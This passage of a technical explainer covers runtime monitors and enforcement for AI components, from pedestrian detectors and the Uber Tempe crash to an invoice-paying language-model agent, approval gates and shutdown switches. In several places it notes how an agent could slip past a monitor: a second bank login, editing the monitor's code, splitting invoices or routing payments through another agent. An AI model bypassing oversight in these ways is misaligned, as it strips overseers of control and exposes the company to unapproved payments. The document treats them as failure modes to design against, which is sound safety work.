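Time limits also prevent needless alarms. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) describes a monitor for a neural network that estimates a taxiing aircraft's position from camera images. The monitor raises an alarm if a heading error above 10 degrees lasts more than 10 seconds. The steering controller corrects shorter deviations by itself.

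### A monitor for a pedestrian detector

In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) applied STL to what they call silent failures, in which an AI component is confidently wrong without triggering an error message. Their framework, FAME, generates a small monitoring program from an STL requirement. They tested it in a driving simulator on a neural network that detects pedestrians. The requirement was that, for any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead, the network's confidence must stay above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of frames.

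The tests covered 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The network failed silently in 31 of the difficult runs, and the monitor caught 29 of those failures, or 93.5 per cent. It raised no false alarms in the ordinary runs, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for its false-alarm rate there is 0 to 3.6 per cent. The monitor used less than 0.1 per cent of the processor time that the network used.

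In two runs, the network's failure left a visible inconsistency in its output. In one, glare from low sun caused the network to lose a pedestrian for 12 consecutive frames. The monitor had no better view of the street than the network, but it caught the failure because a pedestrian tracked at close range can't vanish without leaving the area. In the other, a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian and the network's confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames.

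The monitor missed two failures in which the network confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, because the requirement applied only to objects classified as pedestrians. Yang and Wang treat this as a gap in the specification and propose a new rule that the network must not label a real pedestrian a statue. That rule works in a simulator, where the true identity of every object is available. On a real street, the monitor would need another source for that information, such as a laser scanner. A forged invoice that looks genuine poses the same problem, which rewording the rule will not solve.

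The catch rate is also less impressive than it looks, because Yang and Wang mainly defined failure as a breach of the requirement the monitor checks. With only 31 failures, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 79 to 99 per cent. They counted false alarms only in the ordinary runs, although a confidence threshold is most likely to cause them in bad weather. They acknowledge that the test covered one simulator, one network and one type of requirement.

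### Labels as the weak point

A language model is harder to monitor than a pedestrian detector because it produces text rather than numbers. According to *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025), the model's full reasoning state is inaccessible, so a monitor can observe only the outputs and a few internal signals, such as probabilities. The monitor therefore depends heavily on the labelling function that turns the text into facts.

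The soundness theorem of Alamdari and colleagues shows that the monitor never wrongly reports "violated" or "satisfied", for any formula and any finite history of inputs and outputs. The theorem assumes that the labelling function never assigns a wrong fact or omits a relevant one. It does not guarantee that the monitor will find every violation, because of the gap in progression.

Perfect labels are a lot to ask. If the labelling function makes a mistake at 1 per cent of steps, independently of one another, the chance of at least one mistake in 200 steps is

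1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

In practice, mistakes cluster, perhaps because a model always misreads one officer's style. As a result, fewer runs contain a mistake, but the affected runs contain several.

How much a labelling mistake matters depends on the rule. Here, a missed approval causes a false alarm, which takes up the officer's time. A false approval is worse, because the formula becomes "true" and the monitor stops checking that invoice. If an invoice stays open for 20 steps and the labelling function has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly reporting *auth* at each step, there is about an 18 per cent chance that the monitor will stop checking the invoice by mistake. The company should therefore require strong evidence before it labels anything as an approval, and accept the extra alarms.

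Alamdari and colleagues also offer a monitor that restarts with the original formula after each verdict, so that one wrong label doesn't decide the rest of the run. This version suits rules such as "never leave the kitchen", where each breach counts separately. It would not suit the transfer rule, because an approval at step 2 would satisfy the formula and restart it, and the legitimate payment at step 3 would then count as a violation.

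*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) explains that even a better model can't remove the labelling error that arises when the true label is unsettled, for example when two people label the same image differently. Two careful accountants could likewise disagree about the officer's remark about Dana, and no classifier's label could match both of theirs.

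The remedy is to change the process. If the officer can approve a payment only by pressing a button next to the invoice number, the labelling function looks up a record instead of interpreting language. A company can do this for most facts that its own staff produce, but not for facts that depend on outsiders, such as whether the supplier who emailed new bank details is really the supplier.

### Language models as judges and as labellers

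A company might skip the formula and ask a language model whether the log breaks the rules. Alamdari and colleagues compared this with their own method, in which the model labels individual events and progression checks their order. The three simulated environments were a delivery problem with trucks and 20 packages, a cooking game, and a science laboratory in which an agent measures temperatures. Several language models acted as agents and produced the logs. The rules concerned order and timing, such as delivering package 2 before package 1, or measuring a substance's temperature before putting it in a box.

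Each method was scored over 40 runs in each environment using F1, which combines the share of reports that are correct with the share of real cases found. Methods that used a model only to label events, and progression for the rest of the monitoring, scored highest in every environment. Even small labelling models beat the largest models acting as judges. Some judges also received worked examples and the correct facts for every step, but the facts did not reliably help them. The judges seem to have more difficulty reasoning about sequences than recognising events.

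The labels were far from perfect in one environment:

| Environment | Labelling accuracy across six models |
|---|---|
| Delivery trucks | 77–79% |
| Cooking game | 87–99% |
| Science laboratory | 98–99% |

With the trucks, the largest models labelled no better than the smallest. They may have lacked information, since facts such as "this loading area is free" depend on earlier actions. At 78 per cent accuracy, ten independent labels would contain at least one mistake about 92 per cent of the time. Progression still came out ahead, but this reflects the weakness of the judges more than the quality of the labels.

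The comparison somewhat favours progression, because the same algorithm produced the answer key, using labels from exact hand-written rules. A judge that assigned a violation to a neighbouring step would score lower for what might be a difference of interpretation.

A second set of experiments removed the labelling problem. Each step of an artificial trace described random events, such as a red oval alongside a deer, and the models had to decide whether the whole trace met a rule. A simple rule required one event to occur and another to follow at a later step. A complex one branched into 16 possible sequences.

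- As the gap between the relevant events grew from 1 to 1,000 steps, smaller models began to fail on the simple rule at a gap of about 10 and fell close to guessing. The strongest models kept a high accuracy on the simple rule but deteriorated on the complex one.
- As the number of rules grew from 1 to 20, the smaller models became less accurate even with simple rules, and the strongest models did too with complex ones.
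- More facts per step had a similar effect, and no way of wording the rules reliably helped, even when the prompt included the formula itself.

The models tested included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have overtaken, so the exact gap between events at which accuracy falls is probably out of date. The experiments also barred the models from using other programs. A current model could write a short script to check the trace, but it would then be doing what a monitor does. When the labels are right, progression makes no mistakes about order, whether the events are 10 or 1,000 steps apart, and it takes almost no compute, so there is little reason to leave checking order to a language model.

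### Checking the assumptions behind a proof

A company with a proof of safety also has to observe whether the proof's assumptions still hold. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, state theirs unusually clearly. Their agent learns from camera images, while a filter replaces any unsafe action with a safe one. They assume that

1. the object detector places every relevant object within a distance ε of its true position,
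2. the run starts in a safe state, and safe actions always lead to states that offer another safe action,
3. the model of the surroundings includes whatever the surroundings actually do,
4. the model of the controller includes whatever the controller actually does.

If all four conditions hold throughout a run, every state in it is safe. The theorem does not apply to a run in which any of them fails.

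Some of these assumptions are easy to monitor. The filter can report when it finds no safe action, and a program can compare each command with those the controller model allows. The first assumption, that position error stays within ε, is difficult to monitor because nobody knows an object's true position during operation. Two independent sensors give a partial check. If each is within ε of the truth, their readings can differ by at most 2ε. With ε at half a metre, a disagreement of 1.4 metres proves that at least one sensor is outside its bound. Both sensors may be wrong in the same direction, so agreement does not prove that either is within its bound.

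As a failure case, He and colleagues consider a taxiing aircraft whose camera is partly covered by dirt or an insect. Their monitor reads the network's outputs over time, and its design also allows for data from more trustworthy sources, such as redundant sensors or the pilot's inputs. If the monitor detects a violation of an important property, a switch can replace the network with a fallback component.

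A monitor can check whether the world model agrees with reality by comparing the model's predictions with observations. For example, the vehicle's model may assume that its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s² when a wet road allows only 3. After half a second of full braking from 20 m/s, the model predicts 17.5 m/s and the speedometer shows 18.5. A monitor that tolerates an error of 0.3 m/s detects the discrepancy at once, but the vehicle can no longer stop in time, because it began to brake 50 metres from the wall and needs about 67 metres to stop. Comparing predictions with observations reveals this false assumption only when the vehicle relies on it, so engineers would have to test the brakes earlier or detect the water on the road.

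Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, a position paper without experiments, propose checking whether observations are fresh, whether the model applies, whether the evidence supports its risk estimates, and whether the backup is feasible. They also warn that a hazard missing from the model stays missing however well its probabilities are calibrated. Most of these checks have a counterpart in the invoice office:

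| Check | Vehicle | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Are the observations valid? | The lens is clean and the latest image is recent | The mail feed is live and the scanned invoice is legible |
| Are these the conditions the proof covers? | Speed and weather are within the tested range | The invoice is in dollars and the supplier is on file |
| Does the model match reality? | The brakes slow the vehicle as predicted | The bank balance matches the recorded payments |
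| Is the backup available? | The emergency brake passes its self-test | An officer is on duty and the hold button works |

The third check can reveal payments that bypassed the monitor. If the account held $80,000 this morning and the log shows transfers of $14,200 and $3,100, the balance should be $62,700. If the bank reports $55,600 and no other known activity explains the gap, $7,100 has left the account without passing through the monitor.

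### What to log for the invoice agent

Where the monitor runs determines what it can record. *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schirmer, 2025) compares the options for drones. A monitor on the same computer as the system has direct access to internal data and shares its clock. A monitor on separate hardware keeps running if the system crashes, but it observes less and has to synchronise its clock with the system's. For the invoice agent, a program inside the agent's software can record every document the agent opens. A monitor at the bank connection records only payment instructions, but is harder for a faulty agent to bypass. A company could reasonably use both and store the log where the agent can't change it.

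Schirmer advises collecting the smallest set of signals that the specification requires. For the transfer rule, the payment deadline and the checks on assumptions, the list is still fairly long:

| What to log | Why |
|---|---|
| Every input and output, with a sequence number and the times of sending and arrival | Reveals lost, repeated and reordered messages |
| Each payment instruction before release, and the bank's confirmation | Separates what the agent proposed from what happened |
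| Invoice and order numbers, supplier, amount, currency and bank details | Gives each invoice its own copy of the rule and exposes split invoices |
| Each approval, with the person, the time, the device and the invoice it refers to | Supplies *auth* without interpreting prose, and may expose a stolen password |
| Each label, with the passage behind it and the version of the model that assigned it | Lets staff find and correct labelling errors |
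| The version of each rule and the formula remaining after each change | Explains how the monitor reached its verdict |
| The result of every check on an assumption | Shows whether the proof applied at the time |

Alamdari and colleagues' monitor already produces much of this. It stores the step number, input, output, labels and remaining formula whenever the formula changes. Yang and Wang add the size of the margin and the readings that caused the violation.

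The company can also use the record of labels to measure its labelling errors. If staff check 300 randomly chosen labels by hand and find no mistakes, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent are wrong. To lower that limit to 0.1 per cent, they would have to check about 3,000 and again find no mistakes. Most of those labels would be for cases where nothing relevant happened, so staff should draw a separate sample from the labels that mark an approval.

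## How early a warning must come for a person to act

A monitor that observes everything it needs may still report trouble too late for anyone to prevent it. What an operator can do depends on the *time budget*, the time between a warning and the last moment at which an intervention can still prevent the violation. Six things take time between the start of a problem and its solution:

| Stage | Vehicle approaching a wall | Invoice agent |
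|---|---|---|
| Detection | The next check finds the wall too close | The monitor reads the proposed payment |
| Alert | A tone sounds | A message reaches the officer's phone |
| Understanding | The operator looks up and sees the wall | The officer compares the invoice with the order |
| Decision | Brake or steer | Hold the payment or let it go |
| Action | The operator's foot reaches the pedal | The officer presses the hold button |
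| System's response | The vehicle slows to a stop | The bank cancels the transfer |

Slow detection delays the warning, and a slow system response makes the deadline for effective intervention earlier. The operator has only the time between the warning and that deadline to act.

In the braking example, the vehicle travels at 20 m/s, needs 40 m to stop and has a monitor that checks every 0.5 seconds, so an automatic system has to switch to braking at 50 m. If an operator has to brake instead and takes 3 seconds to respond, the vehicle covers another 60 m in the meantime. The monitor must therefore warn of any obstacle within

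10 m (check) + 60 m (response) + 40 m (stopping) = 110 m,

which is 5.5 seconds away at that speed. In the worst case, the vehicle passes the 110 m mark just after a check. The warning then comes at 100 m and the operator brakes at 40 m, with nothing to spare. An operator who takes 4 seconds hits the wall at 14 m/s, and one who takes 5 seconds hits it at full speed.

### How long drivers take to respond

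*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how quickly people resume control of an automated car. The average times for 520 experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. People took 0.87 seconds on average to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign, and almost 20 seconds when the car gave them a 60-second countdown.

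The slow responses do not show that people were incapable of faster ones. Drivers with more time use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat, and within the same study a longer time budget added 1.35 seconds on average. Other conditions also made a difference:

| Condition | Change in average take-over time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
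| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Reading or watching something without holding it | +0.29 s |
| Second take-over instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Alert by sound or vibration instead of by sight alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and the type of alert each come from five or fewer studies. At 20 m/s, a car travels about 27 m further before the driver takes over if the driver is holding a phone. Much of this delay may be physical, since Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which moving the arms back to the wheel took longer than noticing and understanding the alert.

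Findings on distraction differ. *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles* (2018) analysed 753 simulated take-overs and found that other tasks explained only a minor part of the differences between them. The time budget, traffic density and practice mattered much more. The two results are compatible if most tasks do little harm but holding something does a lot. The experiments behind the model were also very similar, with two crashed cars blocking the lane in each.

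How much an alert helps is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers with an alert responded 0.58 seconds sooner than drivers who had to notice the hazard themselves. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates alerts with 64.7 per cent shorter take-over times, a much larger effect.

Real operators may well be slower than these figures suggest. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and most tested the same people more than once, which makes them faster through practice. An operator who faces a first emergency after months of uneventful driving has had no such practice.

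### Why the average is the wrong figure

If a designer allows exactly the average response time, a large share of operators will respond too late. Suppose responses average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. The braking example then gives these distances:

| Share of operators who respond in time | Response time allowed | Warning distance | Time to the obstacle |
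|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 3.0 s | 110 m | 5.5 s |
| 95% | 5.8 s | 166 m | 8.3 s |
| 99% | 8.1 s | 212 m | 10.6 s |
| 99.9% | 11.6 s | 282 m | 14.1 s |

If the warning comes at 110 m, about four in ten operators could respond too late. The designer has to nearly double the distance to reduce that to one in 100.

Earlier reviews of driving studies gave similar times. Zhang and colleagues cite one in which anything under 7 seconds was considered insufficient for a fully distracted driver, and another in which 10 seconds seemed adequate. These reviews measure the time budget up to the collision, so it includes stopping time. By this measure, the warning at 100 m gives the operator 5 seconds.

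Published averages don't show how slow the slowest responses are. Zhang and colleagues found that the average and the standard deviation rise together (correlation 0.82), so whatever slows people down probably also makes them less predictable. But the studies' averages exclude participants who never reacted. A driver who has fallen asleep may be beyond the 99.999th percentile of response times, which an experiment with 20 or 100 people cannot measure. Zhang and colleagues therefore decline to recommend any time budget as safe.

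A quick response may also be a poor one. Several of the studies found that people with little time braked or steered dangerously hard. Someone who grabs the wheel after one second may have acted before understanding the situation and may swerve into the next lane.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The car was travelling at about 44 mph, or 20 m/s, the speed in the braking example. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official report by US transport safety investigators, reconstructs the last six seconds:

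| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Looking down |
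| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking | Looking down |
| 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough, 5.6 seconds before the crash. The car was then about 108 m from the point of impact, close to the 110 m in the braking example. The software took another 4.4 seconds to recognise the danger. Its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the record of that object's earlier positions. It therefore kept treating a woman walking steadily across the road as something that had just appeared.

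Uber had added the one-second suppression because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but no alert told her to. After that, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded the alert and slowed the car gently. So in an emergency like this one, the operator got no alert until the software's maximum braking could no longer prevent a crash.

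The lost second was probably not decisive by itself. The software's limits allowed braking to increase by only 5 m/s² each second. A rough calculation suggests that braking within those limits from 1.2 seconds before impact would have slowed the car only to between 30 and 35 mph.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the software alerted the operator that it was about to hand over control, and she took control 3 seconds later. If she had needed 3 seconds again, an alert 5.6 seconds before impact would have left her enough time to stop, but an alert at 1.2 seconds would have come too late for her to act.

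The car, a Volvo, had its own collision-avoidance system, which was inactive whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not give priority to one system's commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The Volvo system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked automatically at 1.4 seconds. The automatic braking alone avoided the collision in 17 variations, because slowing the car gave the pedestrian time to get clear, and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. Even so, a warning at 2.5 seconds would have been too late for a driver who needs 3 seconds to act, but automatic braking could still have helped at 1.4 seconds.

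The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she had looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, since someone watching the road does not have to wait for an alert. They also blamed Uber's weak supervision of its operators and its failure to counter their complacency. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut the crew from two people to one less than five months before the crash.

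People keep watch poorly when little happens, so a designer should assume that the operator is looking elsewhere and time the alert accordingly. Uber later told investigators that, by its own estimate, its revised software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. That change would shorten the software's delay, which had taken up most of the time.

### Estimating the risk of a violation

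The operator needed an alert while the pedestrian was still outside the car's path, when a collision was possible but not certain. An ordinary monitor gives no alert at that stage because its verdict is "undecided". A *predictive monitor* estimates the probability of a violation now or within the next k steps, and warns if this exceeds a chosen threshold.

Alamdari and colleagues built one for agents based on language models. At each step, the program

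1. asks the model to continue the run for k more steps, and does this several times,
2. labels the events in each imagined continuation and checks them against the specification,
3. takes the share of continuations that contain a violation as its estimate of the risk.

Suppose a $14,200 invoice has just arrived. If the invoice agent pays it without approval in 3 of 20 continuations, the estimated risk is 15 per cent. Alamdari and colleagues looked three steps ahead and triggered an automatic intervention when the risk was too high. For every model in every test environment, at least one type of intervention reduced violations. They did not measure how often the warnings were right, so the experiments do not show how many false warnings an operator would have received.

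The method assumes that nothing new arrives during the imagined steps, so it cannot anticipate a forged email that arrives a minute later. In the experiments, the model's choices were also more random when it was predicting than when it was acting, which may bias the estimate. Three steps may take only a few seconds, and a person has even less time to act because the continuations must first be generated and checked.

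Small samples often miss a real risk. If the true risk is 5 per cent, the chance that ten independent continuations contain no violation is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

If the true risk of a violation is 5 per cent and the monitor samples ten continuations, it will estimate the risk as zero about 60 per cent of the time. A 95 per cent chance of sampling at least one violation requires 59 continuations, or 299 if the risk is 1 per cent. Ten continuations without a violation rule out only risks above about 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

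Repeating the estimate at every step helps. If the risk stays at 5 per cent for three steps, the chance that all three sets of ten show nothing falls to about 21 per cent. But a warning at the third step leaves the operator two fewer steps to respond than a warning at the first.

### What a longer horizon costs

A monitor that looks further ahead gives the operator more time, but its predictions are less accurate. Suppose a car's monitor predicts that a pedestrian will stop 2 m short of the road. The prediction error is normally distributed, and its standard deviation grows by 0.5 m for every second the monitor looks ahead.

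Automatic braking at 50 m needs a prediction 2.5 seconds ahead. The standard deviation is then 1.25 m, and the chance that the pedestrian will be in the road is about 5 per cent. An operator who takes 3 seconds to respond needs a prediction 5.5 seconds ahead, for which the standard deviation is 2.75 m and the chance is about 23 per cent.

If the monitor warns whenever the risk exceeds 10 per cent, it will alert the operator to this pedestrian, and about three in four such warnings will be false. An automatic system with the same threshold can decide later, when most of the pedestrians who were never going to step out have made that clear. A design that relies on a person therefore has to allow more false warnings than one that brakes by itself, and each false warning gives the operator more reason to ignore the next.

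Raising the threshold to 30 per cent would prevent these warnings, including the one in four that is correct. Better prediction would be more useful. If the standard deviation grew by only 0.25 m per second, the risk 5.5 seconds ahead would be about 7 per cent, and the monitor would not need to issue a warning. Zhang and colleagues likewise recommend longer-range sensors, or cars that exchange information, over new kinds of alert. But the lidar (a laser scanner) on Uber's car had a range of just over 100 m and the radar 180 m, so no software could have used them to give the 212 m of warning that covers 99 per cent of operators in the example above.

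### When an action can wait

A car keeps moving while its operator thinks, but software can hold a payment until the finance officer answers, so a slow answer usually only delays the payment. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish time-critical oversight, as with autonomous vehicles, from the slower deliberation that medical or judicial decisions allow.

This advantage disappears if the software does not hold the action. An agent that sends ten payments a second leaves a person less time to intervene than a car does. In the 3 seconds a driver takes to respond, the agent will have sent 30 payments, and the officer may not yet have unlocked the phone.

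The timing of a hold also matters. The agent can stop safely before a transfer, but if it is stopped halfway through moving the supplier records to a new database, it may leave some suppliers in neither place. The facts can also change during the wait. If the officer approves a payment on Monday and the software releases it on Thursday, the supplier may have withdrawn the invoice on Tuesday. The software should check the facts again before it releases anything.

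Waiting for a person's approval can itself cause harm. Gaube and colleagues describe an AI tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans, and they list delayed diagnosis among the risks, along with missed findings and unnecessary treatment. If the hospital held every alarm until a senior radiologist confirmed it, patients with a real bleed would have to wait too. Likewise, a security agent should be able to lock a stolen account without waiting for approval, because the thief could empty it in the meantime.

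For ordinary payments, the company can compare the two costs. Suppose 1 per cent of $14,200 invoices are forged and the officer catches half of the forgeries. Holding such a payment then saves

0.01 × 0.5 × $14,200 = $71

on average. If the supplier charges $20 for each day of delay, the hold is worth up to three and a half days. If the invoice is for a part without which a production line stands idle at $500 an hour, it is worth less than nine minutes.

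With a daily fee, the officer's average response time is the right figure, because the cost grows steadily with the delay. With a discount that expires at five o'clock, what matters is how often the officer answers too late. If the officer usually answers within two hours but takes more than six for one request in ten, the company will lose about a tenth of the discounts on invoices that arrive at eleven in the morning.

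## Which interventions are possible and what each can guarantee

A finance officer who gets a warning in time still needs an intervention that works. The table lists ten interventions, roughly in order of how much control each takes from the invoice agent.

| Intervention | Who can trigger it | What it needs | What it guarantees | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | Monitor | An operator who is free to act | Nothing about the run | The operator misses the warning |
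| Remind the agent of the rule | Monitor or operator | Access to the agent's prompt | Nothing, though it may lower the risk | The agent breaks the rule anyway |
| Ask for another output | Monitor or operator | An output that has not yet taken effect | Nothing without a further check | Every attempt breaks the rule |
| Replace the output | Enforcement program | A substitute that is known to comply | Compliance, if the world model is right | The substitute is wrong too |
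| Hold for approval | Enforcement program or operator | A gate on every route to the bank | No payment without an approval | The officer approves a bad payment |
| Reduce permissions | Enforcement program or operator | Access controls outside the agent | The agent cannot take the actions removed | The agent has another route |
| Pause | Enforcement program or operator | A state in which waiting is safe | No new actions during the pause | A deadline passes |
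| Hand over | Agent, enforcement program or operator | A person or backup controller that is ready | Whatever the successor can guarantee | The successor is not ready |
| Undo | Enforcement program or operator | A saved state, or help from the recipient | A restored state in the company's own systems | The money is gone |
| Shut down | Enforcement program or operator | A switch that the agent cannot block | No further actions by the agent | Work stays half-finished |

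A more forceful intervention does not always give a stronger guarantee. Holding a $14,200 transfer until someone approves it prevents a violation of the transfer rule, whereas shutting the agent down a minute after the transfer does not undo the violation and may leave other suppliers unpaid.

### Two demands on an enforcement program

Let σ be the trace that a system would produce by itself, and E(σ) the trace after an enforcement program has intervened. For a property P, researchers usually make two demands:

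soundness: E(σ) ∈ P for every σ,

transparency: if σ ∈ P, then E(σ) = σ.

Soundness means the resulting run always meets the specification. Transparency means the program does not change a run that would have met the specification anyway. A program can easily meet one requirement without the other. For the transfer rule, it is sound if it blocks every payment and transparent if it only sends warnings.

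A program that monitors a moving machine is harder to make both sound and transparent, because it has to act on a prediction. In the braking example, the program takes control 50 m from the wall. Some drivers would have braked at 45 m and stopped safely, so the program sometimes changes a correct run. The F-16's collision-avoidance system waits until the last 1.5 seconds to make such cases rare. For the transfer rule, the program doesn't need a prediction because it can inspect the forbidden instruction before the bank receives it. If the labels are correct, the program can be both sound and transparent.

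### What a program that can only halt can enforce

The simplest enforcement program watches each action and halts the system just before one that would break the rule. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which requirements a program of this kind can enforce, and found that they are all safety properties. The argument rests on three limits:

1. The program observes a single run, so its decision cannot depend on what would have happened in another.
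2. It has to decide from what has happened so far. If it lets a run continue, it must find everything up to that point acceptable.
3. It must halt a bad run after finitely many steps.

Every run that the program rejects therefore has a finite beginning that no continuation can fix, which is the definition of a safety property. Basin (2012) gives history-based access control as an example of an enforceable policy. The transfer rule is similar because the agent's permission to pay depends on an earlier approval.

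For some rules about information, no single trace can show a violation. An example is the rule that no supplier may be able to infer the company's bank balance from the agent's behaviour. Checking it requires comparing runs with different balances.

Halting cannot enforce every safety property either. A program can block only actions it controls, and it cannot stop time from passing, so a halted agent still misses the 30-day payment deadline.

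Even a suitable rule can be enforced only if the monitor meets certain conditions. The slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective* list them: the monitor gets control at every relevant event, it can block that event, and nobody can tamper with it. An invoice agent with a second bank login, or with permission to edit the monitor's code, could break the rule even if the monitor's formula were correct.

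### Holding back and inserting actions

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies enforcement programs that can do more than halt the program they monitor. An edit automaton can suppress an action or insert one. By suppressing an action and inserting it later, it can delay the action until more is known.

Suppose every entry in the company's accounts must eventually be followed by the matching payment. The agent makes the entry first and sends the payment afterwards. When the entry arrives, a program that can only halt the agent has no good choice. If it lets the entry through and the agent then crashes, the accounts contain an entry without a payment. If it halts the agent, it may spoil a correct run. An edit automaton can wait:

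| Step | Agent proposes | Program releases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Entry for $14,200 | nothing |
| 2 | Payment of $14,200 | entry, then payment |

If the agent crashes after step 1, the program releases neither action, and the accounts remain correct. The requirement is a liveness property, so the program enforces more than Schneider's limit allows.

Holding actions back works only if the agent can continue without their results. For example, if the agent needs an entry number from the accounting software to write the payment instruction, but the program is holding back the entry until it receives that instruction, neither can proceed.

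Inserting actions can help with deadlines. On day 30 the program could pay an invoice that the agent has not paid, and suppress the agent's payment if it comes later. But the program would have to check that the invoice is valid, which is the judgement the company delegated to the agent.

Edit automata are also difficult to design. Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019) note in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* that one specification can have several edit automata, and that the difficulty of constructing one from a temporal-logic formula is unclear.

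### Reminders, resampling and model substitution

With a language model, a program can also try to obtain a better output from the model itself. Alamdari and colleagues tested three ways of doing this in simulated environments. The agents had to deliver five packages by truck, cook a meal, or mix paints to produce a target colour. Their prompts included the rules at every step, but the agents sometimes broke them. When the three-step predictive monitor estimated too high a risk, the program intervened in one of these ways:

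- *Resampling*: it drew five candidate outputs from the same model and chose the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- *Reminder*: it added the part of the rule that the agent still had to meet to the prompt, in plain language, with an instruction to double-check.
- *Model substitution*: it took the next action from a second copy of the model, whose prompt contained the rules and the past actions but not the task.

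Each method had 40 independent runs, and exact hand-written labels determined which actions counted as violations. The interventions reduced the violation rate overall, but the size of the reduction differed between models and environments. Task performance, measured by deliveries or by progress on the recipe or the paint, did not fall significantly, so the agents were not complying simply by doing less.

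At least one of the three interventions helped in every combination of model and environment, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. If none of them had any effect and the results differed only by chance, at least one would still beat the baseline in three out of four combinations on average. Chance becomes a less plausible explanation as the number of combinations grows, but a company cannot use this result to choose an intervention.

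None of these interventions is sound. Alamdari and colleagues' definition only requires an intervention to leave the predicted risk no higher than before, so reducing it from 60 to 59 per cent would qualify. The new output from model substitution also takes effect without a further check.

Resampling looks very reliable if mistakes are independent. If each output breaks the rule with probability 0.3, the chance that all five do is

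0.3⁵ ≈ 0.002.

But the five outputs come from the same model and prompt, so a model that misreads "fine by me if Dana is happy" as an approval will probably do so in most of them. If all five samples share this error in 10 per cent of cases, resampling cannot bring the failure rate below 10 per cent.

A company can still build a sound system around resampling. The program has to check every candidate before releasing it and, if all five fail, use a fallback that is certain to comply. For the transfer rule, the fallback is to send nothing. If the labels are right, the agent then never breaks the rule, and resampling only affects how often it gets useful work done.

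### Approval gates and permissions

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a language in which the author of a rule also chooses the response. A rule consists of a triggering event, the conditions to check and the action to take if they hold. The possible actions are to stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a predefined action, or have the model re-examine its own plan. The transfer rule could look like this:

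| Part of the rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The agent is about to send a transfer |
| Conditions | The amount is above $10,000, and there is no approval on record for this invoice |
| Response | Ask the user |

In Wang and colleagues' tests, AgentSpec prevented unsafe actions by coding agents in more than 90 per cent of cases, and its checks took only milliseconds. The strength of the guarantee depends on which intervention it uses. Stopping the agent works whatever the model would have done next, while self-examination relies on the same model that proposed the action. Asking the user ensures that somebody answers, but the answer may be wrong, and most testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command when they saw one.

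What the gate can guarantee also depends on exactly what the officer approves. If the agent changes the account number after the officer approves an invoice, the monitor still records *auth* before *pay*, even though the money goes to an account the officer did not approve. The gate should therefore store the amount, recipient and account when the officer approves the invoice, and refuse any transfer that differs.

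The company must also decide what happens if nobody answers. The transfer rule still holds if the gate cancels the payment, but not if it releases the payment after two hours unless someone objects. In that case the officer has only a veto, and large payments go out unapproved whenever the officer is away.

Reducing permissions requires much less information. If the agent's bank login cannot send more than $10,000 at a time, no forged email or labelling mistake can produce a larger transfer. After an alert, the officer can remove the agent's power to pay but still let it read invoices and draft payments. A fixed limit also blocks larger payments that someone has approved, so those need a separate route. The limit does not stop a large payment that is split across several smaller invoices, and it fails if the agent can ask another agent with a higher limit to make the payment.

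### Why stopping is not always safe

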